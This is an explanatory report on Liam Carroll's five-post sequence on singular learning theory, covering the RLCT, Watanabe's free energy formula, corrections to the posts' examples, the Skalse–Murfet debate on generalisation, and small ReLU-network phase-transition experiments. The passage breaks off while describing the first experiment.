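# Liam Carroll's "Distilling Singular Learning Theory"

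## What the sequence is and the statistical problem it starts from

*Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, by Liam Carroll (2023), is a sequence of five posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected websites for discussing artificial intelligence and its risks. It introduces singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years. SLT is a Bayesian theory of learning for statistical models in which many different parameter settings can produce exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind, but much of classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings always produce different predictions.

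Carroll explains in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, a page on a personal website, that the posts rework *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, the master's thesis Carroll wrote at the University of Melbourne in 2021 under the mathematician Daniel Murfet. In February 2023 the Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, awarded $8,000 for six weeks of work on the rewriting. The posts, numbered from zero, came out between 16 and 24 June 2023, to coincide with a workshop on SLT and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

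- Post 0, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, outlines the argument and lists the literature.
- Post 1, "The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks" (16 June), separates regular from singular models and introduces the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), Watanabe's replacement for the parameter count.
- Post 2, "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor" (18 June), presents Watanabe's central formula as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.
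- Post 3, "Neural Networks are Singular" (20 June), classifies the parameter settings that compute the same function in a small two-layer network.
- Post 4, "Phase Transitions in Neural Networks" (24 June), reports experiments in which the favoured kind of solution changes as the function to be learned changes.

Carroll had also planned a post on alignment, but that material went into a separate research agenda. The sequence requires a basic grasp of Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, but not algebraic geometry, on which Watanabe's proofs rest. Carroll cautions in Post 0 that Watanabe has proved the core theorems, but their implications for modern deep learning and any use in alignment are "still speculative". One reason for the caution is that the theorems concern a probability distribution over all parameter settings, whereas engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient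 descent (SGD), which ends at a single one.

### The Bayesian setting

The data D_n are n input-output pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_n, y_n), drawn independently from a true distribution q(y|x)q(x). Carroll treats the input distribution q(x) as known and aims to learn q(y|x), the distribution of outputs given inputs. The model is a family of candidate distributions p(y|x, w), one for each parameter w in a bounded region W of d-dimensional space. A prior φ(w) sets the probability distribution over W before any data are observed.

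The empirical loss measures how badly a parameter fits the data:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w).

In the sequence's main case the model is a function f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. L_n is then half the mean squared error plus a constant, which for a single output is ½·log 2π, or about 0.919. Bayes' rule combines loss and prior into the posterior, the distribution over parameters once the data are in:

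p(w | D_n) = φ(w) · exp(−n·L_n(w)) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n·L_n(w)) dw.

The normalising integral Z_n makes the posterior add up to one. It is also the probability of the observed outputs under the model class, averaged over the prior, which is why statisticians call it the evidence. Its negative logarithm, F_n = −log Z_n, is called the free energy, a name from statistical physics, where the same integral appears.

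One can take the integral over a region of W. Dividing that integral by Z_n gives the region's posterior probability, so the one with lower free energy of any two regions has the higher posterior probability. Carroll told a reader who asked about this that the comparison never requires Z_n, because it is the same for both regions.

The last ingredient is a quantity that nobody can compute in practice, since it involves the truth. K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model at w:

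K(w) = ∫∫ q(y|x) q(x) · log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x, w) ] dx dy.

K(w), which Carroll calls the loss landscape, is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model at w matches the truth. Such a w is called a true parameter. In the regression case with a true parameter w*, K(w) is half the average squared difference between f(x, w) and f(x, w*). As n grows, L_n(w) approaches K(w) plus a constant that does not depend on w, so the shape of K determines where the posterior concentrates.

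### The Bayesian information criterion

Z_n can rarely be computed for a sizeable model, so the practical question is how F_n behaves when n is large. The classical answer is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which post 1 derives to find the step that fails for neural networks.

Let ŵ be the parameter with the lowest empirical loss, the maximum likelihood estimate. The first derivatives of L_n vanish there, so close to ŵ

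L_n(w) ≈ L_n(ŵ) + ½ · (w − ŵ)ᵀ J (w − ŵ),

where J is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the model can represent the truth, J approaches the Fisher information matrix I as data accumulate. This matrix records how sharply the model's predicted distribution changes when the parameters move a little in each direction. Putting the approximation into Z_n, and treating the prior as constant near ŵ, gives

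Z_n ≈ exp(−n·L_n(ŵ)) · φ(ŵ) · ∫ exp(−(n/2) · (w − ŵ)ᵀ I (w − ŵ)) dw.

What remains under the integral sign is a Gaussian bell with covariance I⁻¹/n, and its integral is (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det I). Taking minus the logarithm,

F_n ≈ n·L_n(ŵ) + (d/2)·log n − log φ(ŵ) − (d/2)·log 2π + ½·log det I.

(Post 1 prints the final term without its logarithm.) Only the first two terms, n·L_n(ŵ) + (d/2)·log n, grow with n, and together they are the BIC. The second term arises because the bell's width in each of the d directions is proportional to 1/√n, so each direction multiplies Z_n by a factor proportional to 1/√n and adds ½·log n to the free energy. The prior's slope at ŵ contributes a term linear in w − ŵ, which averages to zero over the symmetric bell, as Carroll explained when a reader asked about the step.

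Post 1 is imprecise when it expands around a true parameter and concludes that this parameter is the maximum likelihood estimate, since the two usually differ in a finite sample. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the BIC at the estimate. In the models for which the derivation works, using the true parameter instead of the estimate changes the formula for F_n by an amount that stays bounded as n grows, so the two leading terms still hold.

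For other models, the Gaussian integral fails. It divides by √(det I), which is zero if I has no inverse. In a direction where the matrix vanishes, the quadratic approximation is flat, so the integral along that direction is infinite. The true value of Z_n then depends on the higher-order terms that the approximation dropped, or on where the parameter space ends. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that for neural networks, it is not appropriate to divide by the determinant of the Hessian or to use the Laplace approximation, the usual name for replacing a posterior with a Gaussian.

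### A worked example with polynomials

Where the BIC holds, it can be used to choose between models. Post 2 illustrates this with 61 points from the curve y = x² plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15, with x uniform between −1 and 1. Carroll fits four polynomials by least squares and compares their BIC scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | L_n at best fit | BIC as published | BIC recomputed |
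|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.9668 | 63.09 | 63.09 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.9283 | 62.80 | 62.79 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.9280 | 64.83 | 64.83 |
| Degree 15 | 16 | 0.9243 | 87.22 | 89.27 |

The quadratic scores best, as it should. The cubic and the degree-15 polynomial fit slightly better, but the improvement is smaller than the penalty for their extra parameters, which is ½·log 61 ≈ 2.06 per parameter.

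The published table has a slip. Its column headed d lists the degrees 1, 2, 3 and 15, where the formula calls for the number of coefficients, one more in each case. The first three scores nevertheless use the right counts. The last uses 15 parameters instead of 16, and the correct value is about 89.3. The ranking does not change. (The gap of 0.01 for the quadratic comes from rounding in the printed losses.)

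A second oddity, which matters more for reading the numbers, is that the quadratic beats the straight line by only 0.3, even though the data plainly lie on a parabola. This happens because the model fixes the noise variance at 1, while the noise in the data has variance 0.0225. A footnote in the post gives the true distribution variance 1 as well, but the reported losses fit the smaller figure, since the quadratic's residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.14. With the variance set too high, real misfit counts as ordinary noise in the score. Rescoring the same fits with variance 0.0225 keeps the quadratic first and puts the straight line last, roughly 100 behind, so the example is still a sound illustration of the trade-off.

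Carroll uses the straight-line model for one more purpose. With intercept w₀ and slope w₁, its divergence from the truth is

K(w₀, w₁) = w₁²/6 + ½·(w₀ − ⅓)² + 2/45,

a bowl with a single lowest point. (The 2/45 is the misfit that no straight line can remove.) The curvature of the bowl is the same everywhere, and the complexity charge of (d/2)·log n is the same for every line in the family. A statistician who wants a different trade-off between fit and complexity has to move to another family. This is the feature that, according to the sequence, neural networks lack.

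### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions (identifiability) and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, hence invertible, at every parameter. Watanabe calls every other model singular. Singular models include neural networks, mixtures of Gaussians, hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks, reduced rank regression, and in general any model with layers or hidden variables. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) repeats the definition and adds that the BIC is not valid for singular models.

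That 2025 paper also notes that no normal distribution approximates the posterior of a singular model, which is another way of saying that the Gaussian step fails.

The second condition matters more than the first. Suppose a model breaks only the first, so that a handful of separate parameters give the same distribution and the matrix is invertible at each. Swapping two hidden units of a network has this effect, ignoring the network's other symmetries. The posterior then has several identical bell-shaped peaks instead of one. With k peaks, Z_n is k times larger and F_n is lower by log k, which does not grow with n. For this reason, Carroll told a reader that such cases are not particularly interesting. The sequence calls a model "strictly singular" only if its Fisher matrix is degenerate (not invertible) at some parameter. From here on, this report uses "singular" in that narrower sense.

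For a regression model, the entry of the Fisher matrix in row j and column k is the average over inputs of (∂f/∂w_j)·(∂f/∂w_k). The matrix is therefore degenerate exactly when the derivatives of f with respect to its parameters are linearly dependent as functions of x, which means that some small combined change of the parameters leaves the output unchanged to first order. This condition does not depend on the true distribution. At a true parameter, however, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of K, so degeneracy there means that K has zero curvature in some direction.

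Watanabe also defines regularity relative to a particular truth, requiring that the best parameter be unique and that the Hessian there be positive definite. A singular model class can still be regular relative to some truths. For example, if f(x, w) = w³x and the inputs have mean square 1, the Fisher information is 9w⁴, which vanishes only at w = 0, so the model class is singular. If the true parameter is 1, K still has an ordinary quadratic minimum there and the BIC derivation works. The derivation fails if the true parameter is 0, because then K = ½·w⁶.

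### Why the rank of the matrix is not enough

An obvious way to handle a degenerate matrix is to use its rank, which counts only the directions in which it is not degenerate. Post 1 tries this on two small landscapes, each with d = 2.

In the first example, K = w₁². The Hessian has a 2 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 1. The true parameters form the line w₁ = 0, and w₂ has no effect. One can delete w₂ to get a regular model with one parameter, or keep it and replace d with 1 in the BIC. The same fix works whenever suitable coordinates make K a sum of squares of some of the parameters, independent of the rest. Carroll calls these cases minimally singular.

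The second landscape is K = ½·w₁²·w₂². A model that produces it is f(x, w) = w₁w₂x, a linear network with one hidden unit, again with inputs of mean square 1 and with a true function that is zero everywhere. The true parameters are now the two axes, which cross at the origin. The Hessian is

[ w₂²  2w₁w₂ ]
[ 2w₁w₂  w₁² ]

and at the origin every entry is zero. The rank is 0, and the repaired BIC would charge nothing for complexity, as if K were flat around the origin and neither parameter mattered. But K is not flat there. Along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ = t it rises as ½·t⁴, a rise that second derivatives at the origin cannot detect. Nor is there a parameter to delete: setting either one permanently to zero would leave a model that can compute only the zero function.

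The error carries over to the free energy. K is positive everywhere off the axes, so as n grows, exp(−nK) goes to zero there, and so does its integral over a small square around the origin. The free energy of the square therefore rises without limit. The rank implies zero effective dimensions, in which case the integral would settle at a positive constant and the free energy would level off. The full parameter count, d = 2, implies too fast a rise. A usable measure of dimension has to reflect how K behaves throughout a neighbourhood of the true parameters, not only its second derivatives at a single point. Watanabe proposes the RLCT as this measure.

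## The learning coefficient, the free energy formula and the dispute over generalisation

The RLCT, written λ, measures volume instead of counting parameters. Choose a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set where K(w) < ε, which contains the parameters that are true or nearly true. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and the whole number m is the multiplicity. Post 1 omits the factor with the logarithm. The omission does not change λ, since powers of ε dominate powers of its logarithm, but m returns in the free energy.

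With one parameter and a uniform prior, the set where K < ε for K = w² is the interval |w| < √ε. Its length is 2·ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For K = w⁴ the length is 2·ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. In a regular model with d parameters, the set is roughly an ellipsoid with axes proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. The effective dimension is therefore 2λ, which is 1/2 for K = w⁴.

For the landscape K = ½·w₁²·w₂², the region where K < ε is |w₁w₂| < s, with s = √(2ε). Its area within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1 is 4s·(1 + log(1/s)). For small ε, this area scales as ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The effective dimension is therefore 1, whereas the rank of the Hessian implied 0 and the parameter count implied 2.

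If the best parameter lies inside W and the prior is positive there, λ is at most d/2. This is because K rises from its minimum no faster than quadratically, so the nearly true set contains a ball of radius proportional to √ε, and V(ε) cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2). Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to √(det I), fails the positivity condition at singularities because it vanishes there, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2.

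### Reading λ from exponents

One can read λ directly from K when K is in normal crossing form, meaning a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) · … · w_d^(2k_d), possibly times a factor that is never zero. Then λ is the smallest value of 1/(2k_j) among the parameters with k_j > 0, and m is the number of parameters that attain it. For w₁⁴·w₂² the values are 1/4 and 1/2, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

Even K = w₁² + w₂² is not in this form, but the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²·(1 + u₂²). The substitution also multiplies areas by |u₁|, its Jacobian. When the Jacobian contains u_j to the power h_j, the contribution of u_j becomes (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Here h₁ = k₁ = 1, so the contribution is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2, as it should for an ordinary bowl.

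Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that a suitable substitution exists whenever K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. If the substitution needs several coordinate patches, λ is the smallest value over all of them. The substitution is not unique, but every valid choice gives the same λ and m.

Watanabe works through a small neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one of four patches, with the new coordinates also called a, b and c, K becomes a²b⁴(1 + c²) and the Jacobian is |ab²|. Here a contributes 1 and b contributes 3/4. No other patch gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three parameters. Doing the same for a large network is harder, and *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) calls finding λ and m "generally challenging".

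### The free energy formula and a misprint

The link from volume to the posterior is short. The factor exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n and close to 0 where K is far above it. Apart from a factor exp(−n·L_n(w₀)), where w₀ is an optimal parameter, Z_n is therefore roughly V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + O_p(1).

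The last term is random but does not grow with n. Watanabe's proof also accounts for the random difference between L_n and its limit, which this sketch leaves out. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the BIC.

Post 2, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor*, gives a different formula. It replaces the log log n term with U_n·√(λ·log n / 2), where U_n is a random variable with mean zero. A reader objected in the comments that this is the expansion of a different quantity, Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC).

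The reader was right. One theorem in Watanabe's 2012 paper gives the free energy in the form above, and another gives the expression from post 2, with WBIC on the left-hand side. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) also states the two expansions separately, and puts the gap between WBIC and the free energy at order √(log n), which can grow with n but more slowly than λ·log n. The first two terms of the expansions agree, and post 2's argument uses only those two.

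The post then calls the sum n·L_n(w₀) + λ·log n the WBIC. This sum cannot be computed from data alone, because w₀ and λ depend on the true distribution. Watanabe devised WBIC to avoid this problem. It is the average of n·L_n(w) over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n, and it requires only the data and the model.

Watanabe tested WBIC on reduced rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer. The networks had six inputs, six outputs and between one and six hidden units, and the true function needed three. In all 100 simulated data sets of 500 points each, WBIC was lowest for the network with three hidden units. Comparing the averages at two exponents also gave estimates of λ.

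| Hidden units | Parameters d | d/2 | λ in theory | λ estimated (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

Going from three hidden units to six doubles the number of parameters but raises λ only from 13.5 to 17. The extra units would increase the BIC's penalty term by 18·log 500 ≈ 112, but they increase λ·log n by only about 22. The measured rise in WBIC averaged 16.6.

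### Two wells in one dimension

The main idea of post 2 is that the formula also applies to a region of parameter space, using that region's own best parameter and λ. In a singular model λ varies from place to place, so the posterior can trade off accuracy against complexity within one model class. Between equally accurate regions, the one with lower λ gets more probability. If their accuracy differs, the difference is multiplied by n, so as n grows it outweighs any difference in λ, which is multiplied only by log n.

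In the later debate, Murfet warned against reading λ as the size of a region, because a region's total prior volume affects only the term that stays bounded. Murfet prefers to interpret λ in terms of bits. Halving the error ε multiplies V(ε) by about 2^(−λ), so it requires about λ more bits of precision in the parameters.

Carroll's first example is K(w) = (w + 1)²·(w − 1)⁴ on the interval from −2 to 2, with a uniform prior. Both minima, w = −1 and w = 1, are true parameters. Near −1 the function is approximately 16(w + 1)², so λ = 1/2, and near 1 it is approximately 4(w − 1)⁴, so λ = 1/4. The flatter minimum at w = 1 should therefore have more of the posterior around it, and Carroll's numerical integration confirms this. Integrating the two leading terms gives odds in its favour of about 2.9·n^(1/4), or 9 to 1 at n = 100 and 29 to 1 at n = 10,000.

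The second example is meant to show a simple but slightly wrong solution winning while data are scarce. Carroll raises the well at w = 1 by C = 0.1, using

K(w) = (w + 1)²·((w − 1 − h)⁴ − k),

with h and k chosen so that w = 1 is still a local minimum, now at height 0.1. The post keeps λ = 1/4 for this well. In its plots the raised well holds more probability up to about n = 17, after which the true parameter takes over.

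The switch is real, but the stated λ is wrong. The two conditions on h and k give h ≈ 0.184, so the second derivative of K at w = 1 is no longer zero but about 1.48. The raised well is therefore an ordinary quadratic minimum with λ = 1/2, the same as the other well. The wells differ in width, since the second derivative at w = −1 is about 45.6. Treating both wells as parabolas puts the crossing at n = ½·log(45.6/1.48)/0.1 ≈ 17, with no difference in λ. The post's own formulas predict no switch, because ¼·log n is smaller than 0.1·n for every n. Carroll concedes in a footnote that they are not an adequate approximation at low n.

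Two separate wells properly show the mechanism that post 2 was meant to illustrate. One is 16u² and the other is 0.01 + 4u⁴, where u is the distance from the bottom of each well. Now λ really is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. The leading terms of their free energies, ½·log n and 0.01·n + ¼·log n, cross near n = 120. Even here, including the constant terms, which reflect the widths of the wells, doubles the crossing point to about n = 244. The flatter, less accurate well has the lower free energy before that point and the higher one after it.

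The slip is relevant to a wider objection. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that Watanabe's approximation is exact only if the singularity is exact in the limit of infinite data, and that the approximation's errors at finite n can be very large in high-dimensional systems such as neural networks. In Carroll's second example, a small shift removed the singularity.

### From free energy to generalisation

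Post 2 also connects λ to prediction. A Bayesian predicts a new output by averaging p(y|x, w) over the posterior. The Bayes generalisation loss G_n is the expected value of minus the logarithm of that averaged prediction on fresh data. The predictive probability of one more observation is Z_{n+1}/Z_n, so G_n equals the expected increase in free energy when that observation arrives. Since log(n + 1) − log n ≈ 1/n, the free energy formula suggests

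E[G_n] = L(w₀) + λ/n + o(1/n),

where L(w₀) is the lowest expected loss the model can reach and o(1/n) is an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. The subtraction is only a heuristic, because the bounded terms could also change between n and n + 1, but Watanabe has proved the result.

A singular model thus has a lower expected loss than a regular model with the same L(w₀) and the same number of parameters. For the linear network with six hidden units, the expected loss exceeds L(w₀) by about 17/n, instead of 36/n for a regular model. Carroll concludes that this is why neural networks can generalise well, but adds "sort of", because SGD need not find the regions that the posterior favours.

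### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse objected to the conclusion on grounds that do not depend on SGD. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, published in November 2023, Skalse argued that SLT does not explain generalisation in neural networks, and later in the thread called the title of post 2 misleading. Skalse asked why a network with 500,000 parameters does well after training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, when it could have fitted them with countless functions that fail on new images. A polynomial with as many parameters would be expected to fail. Skalse's argument is that the network must be biased towards simple functions, whereas SLT shows a bias towards low λ, and nothing in the theory makes a function with low λ simple.

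Skalse gave the example of a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four, where each coefficient is a product of one to five parameters. The simplest function that fits the single data point (1, 1) is a constant, but Skalse argued that a more complicated function has the lowest λ because its parameters can change in more directions without changing the function.

Counting directions is misleading here. If one of these polynomials is the truth and the inputs are spread over an interval, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not its true value is zero. So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial, and only the multiplicity can differ. With only the single data point, λ is 1/2 for every solution.

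A simpler model does support Skalse's general point. Let f(x, w) = (2w − w²)·x⁴, which is the zero function at w = 0 and x⁴ at w = 1. When the zero function is the true function, K is quadratic near w = 0 and λ = 1/2. When x⁴ is the true function, K is proportional to (w − 1)⁴ and λ = 1/4, so the more complicated function has the lower λ.

Murfet accepted that such models exist, and replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly true parameter within a given model. This differs from the complexity of the function itself, such as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Murfet then separated two questions that people conflate as the generalisation puzzle. The first is how models with more parameters than they seem to need can generalise at all, given how heavily the BIC would penalise them. Murfet thinks SLT comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the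 infinite-data limit, the step from Bayesian loss to ordinary test error, and a technical condition on the variance of the loss. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Murfet called the existing results "far from resolving" this question.

Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, and added that how such models can generalise is not very mysterious to a Bayesian. The remaining dispute was over how much SLT contributes to the harder question. For a single parameter drawn from the posterior, the expected loss is about L(w₀) + (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity from Watanabe's theory. Murfet argued that this reduces the problem to explaining why L(w₀), λ and ν are low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse granted that the reduction is relevant and non-trivial, but expects more from studying the map from parameters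 to functions. On that account, randomly chosen parameters are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one, and SGD behaves roughly like random sampling among the parameters that fit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues take this approach in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, where a network's architecture determines its prior over functions.

Other commenters gave reasons to expect low λ to correlate with simplicity in neural networks. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and the model has four, the spare unit can duplicate another or switch off, and the parameters can then vary in several ways without changing the output. Data from a four-unit network leave no such freedom. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces, and when two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can move without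 changing the function. Skalse agreed that the polynomial example is "definitely pathological" and that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. But this correlation is an additional assumption about networks that does not follow from Watanabe's theorems.

Skalse also questioned the use of the infinite-data limit. Classical learning theory already shows that a learner of limited capacity that minimises its training error will, given enough data, get close to the best function it can express. Good generalisation in that limit therefore needs no new explanation. Murfet answered that whether the asymptotic formulas are useful at realistic sample sizes is an empirical question, and that they had worked surprisingly well in small models. Murfet considered the question open for models and data sets on the scale of large language models.

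Carroll defended the title as "sufficiently ambiguous" and argued that saying networks "can obey" Occam's razor would have hidden the main point. Linear regression can also produce simple functions if its higher coefficients happen to be zero, Carroll explained, but its posterior does not concentrate on those functions. Carroll added that an attention-grabbing opening was justified because almost nobody knew of SLT at the time, and that the text claims only a "capacity to generalise well". Carroll also suggested that the criticism was really of SLT's proponents, since Watanabe makes no such claims about deep learning. Skalse agreed that the theorems are true and non-trivial.

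The defence holds for most of the post's text but less well for its title, which describes what networks do. Murfet called Carroll's wording careful but conceded that readers could come away believing SLT had explained why neural networks generalise, and had met people who believed it. Murfet now valued the theory for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, where Skalse also expected it to help. The stronger claim persists in a summary published with *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk by Jesse Hoogland (2025), who had written another popular introduction to SLT. The summary states that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

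## Phases and phase transitions in small ReLU networks

Post 4 is about phase transitions, which Murfet and Skalse both expected SLT to help with, and post 3 provides the background. The networks in both posts are far smaller than any in practical use. Carroll described them to a critic as "a seed from which to generalise" to deeper networks.

They use the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). With two inputs, one hidden layer of d units (which Carroll calls nodes) and one output, the network computes

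f(x, w) = c + Σ q_i · ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i),

where ⟨w_i, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the two inputs. Each node has two incoming weights, a bias b_i and an outgoing weight q_i, so together with the constant c there are 4d + 1 parameters. A node is active on one side of a line in the input plane, its activation boundary, and outputs zero on the other side. The function therefore consists of flat pieces that meet along these lines.

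### Four ways to change the parameters but not the function

Multiplying a node's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weight by α changes nothing, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). This scaling symmetry is enough to make the Fisher matrix degenerate everywhere. Take the smallest case, f = q·ReLU(wx). Where the node is active, ∂f/∂w = qx and ∂f/∂q = wx, and elsewhere both are zero. So for every input

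w·∂f/∂w − q·∂f/∂q = 0,

which is the linear dependence that defines a degenerate matrix. If the true function is θ₀·ReLU(x) with θ₀ > 0, and the inputs are uniform around zero with mean square 1, then K = ¼·(wq − θ₀)² for positive w and q. (Post 3 omits the factor ¼.) The true parameters form the curve wq = θ₀, the floor of a valley.

K depends only on the product wq here, so the two parameters count as one and λ = 1/2. Scaling removes one parameter per working node throughout the parameter space, so it favors no region over another. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *31*, Murfet likewise treats scaling by itself as uninteresting and stresses degeneracy that differs between regions. Permuting the nodes is even less interesting, since it only produces identical copies of each region.

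The third symmetry reverses the orientation of nodes, so that each becomes active on the other side of its boundary. Post 3 illustrates it with a function of one input:

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(−x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1).

Both sides equal 1 − x for x < −1, 2 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and x + 1 for x > 1. Between −1 and 1, neither node on the left-hand side is active, while both nodes on the right-hand side are active and their slopes cancel.

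Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), reversing a group of nodes subtracts the sum of their terms q_i·(⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i) from the output. If the vectors q_i·w_i add up to zero, this sum is constant and adjusting c cancels it. Otherwise a term linear in x remains and the function changes. Most true functions therefore do not allow any reversal.

The fourth symmetry arises when the model has more than the m nodes needed to represent the truth. Each extra node can be degenerate, with w_i = 0 or q_i = 0, so that it adds at most a constant. Or it can share the boundary of a node already in use, provided their slopes add up to the right total.

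Carroll's thesis proves that this list is complete if the true network has no unnecessary nodes, each node has its own boundary, and the inputs range over the whole plane. The proof starts from the fact that two networks that compute the same function must bend along the same lines, each of which must be some node's boundary. The change of slope across a line then fixes q_i·w_i up to orientation. This leaves undetermined only the numbering of the nodes, their scaling, any permissible reversals, and how nodes that share a line divide the change of slope between them.

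Carroll points out that there are more possibilities on a bounded set of inputs. A node whose boundary misses the set can be off for every input, and then all four of its parameters can vary freely. In the experiments below, a node drawn at random from the prior has about an 11% probability of being off everywhere on the input square.

Phuong and Lampert proved that almost all ReLU networks of certain shapes have only the scaling and permutation symmetries. Exact reversals and surplus nodes have probability zero under any smooth distribution of weights, but Carroll argues that they still matter because parameters close to these exact cases compute almost the same function. This agrees with the definition of λ, to which nearly true parameters also contribute.

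### A spare node in one dimension

Surplus nodes matter most for the sequence because they are supposed to give different regions of one network's parameter space different values of λ. Post 3 motivates this with the true function ReLU(x) and the model ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x). The true parameters form the segment w₁ + w₂ = 1 with both weights non-negative, and one node is off at each end. Carroll observes that K has slightly wider bowls at the ends, and expects a lower λ and more posterior probability there.

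The example does not support this. Along the segment, the parameters with K < ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The bowl at each end adds only an area proportional to ε, which is negligible compared with the strip for small ε, so λ = 1/2 at the ends as well as in the middle. A small disc around an end also contains half as much of the strip as one around an interior point, so for large n it holds less posterior probability. Switching a node off brings no benefit here because the model fixes the node's bias and outgoing weight, so no other parameters become free. In the full network, switching a node off does free other parameters, and the conclusion changes.

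### What counts as a phase transition

Post 4 takes its vocabulary from physics. In a system at a fixed temperature, the probability of a microscopic state is proportional to exp(−H), where H is its energy (in suitable units). The posterior has the same form, with n·L_n(w) as the energy if the prior is uniform. Water at normal pressure boils at 100°C because above that temperature the gas phase has a lower free energy than the liquid phase.

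Carroll defines a phase as a neighbourhood in parameter space that contains a singularity of interest. The idea is useful only if the regions differ in their geometry, though Carroll concedes that one could call any region a phase. A phase transition is a drastic change in the posterior as the number of data points, the model, the prior or the true distribution varies.

In a first-order transition, the lowest free energy passes from one phase to another. Carroll's example is the switch between the two wells of post 2 near n = 17. In a second-order transition, two phases merge, or a local minimum appears or disappears. Carroll notes that this is not a full classification.

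The post also describes phase transitions as discontinuities in the free energy or its derivatives. For finite n, this holds only if the free energy is taken to be the lower of the two phases' free energies, F₁ and F₂. The combined free energy of both phases, −log(exp(−F₁) + exp(−F₂)), is smooth where F₁ and F₂ cross.

To illustrate a merger, Carroll uses

K(w; θ) = (w + 1 − θ)²·(w − 1 + θ)⁴.

At θ = 0 this is the landscape from post 2, with equally deep wells at −1 and 1, where λ is 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. As θ increases, the wells move towards the origin, and at θ = 1 they meet there, giving K = w⁶. The interval where w⁶ < ε has length 2·ε^(1/6), so λ falls to 1/6.

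With finite data, the wells merge in the posterior before they merge in K. The barrier between them has height 1.4·(1 − θ)⁶. At n = 1,000, n times this height drops below 1 at about θ = 0.7, and above that value the posterior hardly separates the wells. Carroll makes a similar concession in a footnote, calling it "a little bit disingenuous" to speak of two phases when the wells are very close.

### How Carroll ran the experiments

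Both experiments come from the 2021 thesis, and Carroll has published the code. The inputs are drawn uniformly from the square [−1, 1]², and every parameter has a standard normal prior. Carroll sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes new parameters by simulating the motion of a particle over the landscape. For each true distribution, Carroll ran four trials of 20,000 samples. The post does not give the number of data points n, so the results can't be compared numerically with the free energy formula.

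The plots show each node's effective weight, |q_i|·w_i, which removes the scaling symmetry. Replacing the separate weights q_i and w_i with this effective weight preserves the function only if q_i is not negative, and Carroll excluded samples with a negative q_i.

Carroll did not measure λ or the free energy, because estimating them by sampling was then very difficult. His evidence is plots of the samples and the share that falls in each phase. Two months after the posts, *Quantifying degeneracy in singular models via the learning coefficient* (2023) supplied an estimator of λ near a single parameter. But *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers, still describes how well samplers explore degenerate posteriors, and with what guarantees, as open questions.

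### Two nodes rotate into one

The model in the first experiment has two nodes and nine parameters. The true function is

ReLU(cos θ·x₁ + sin θ·x₂ − ⅓) + ReLU(−cos θ·x₁ + sin θ·x₂ − ⅓).

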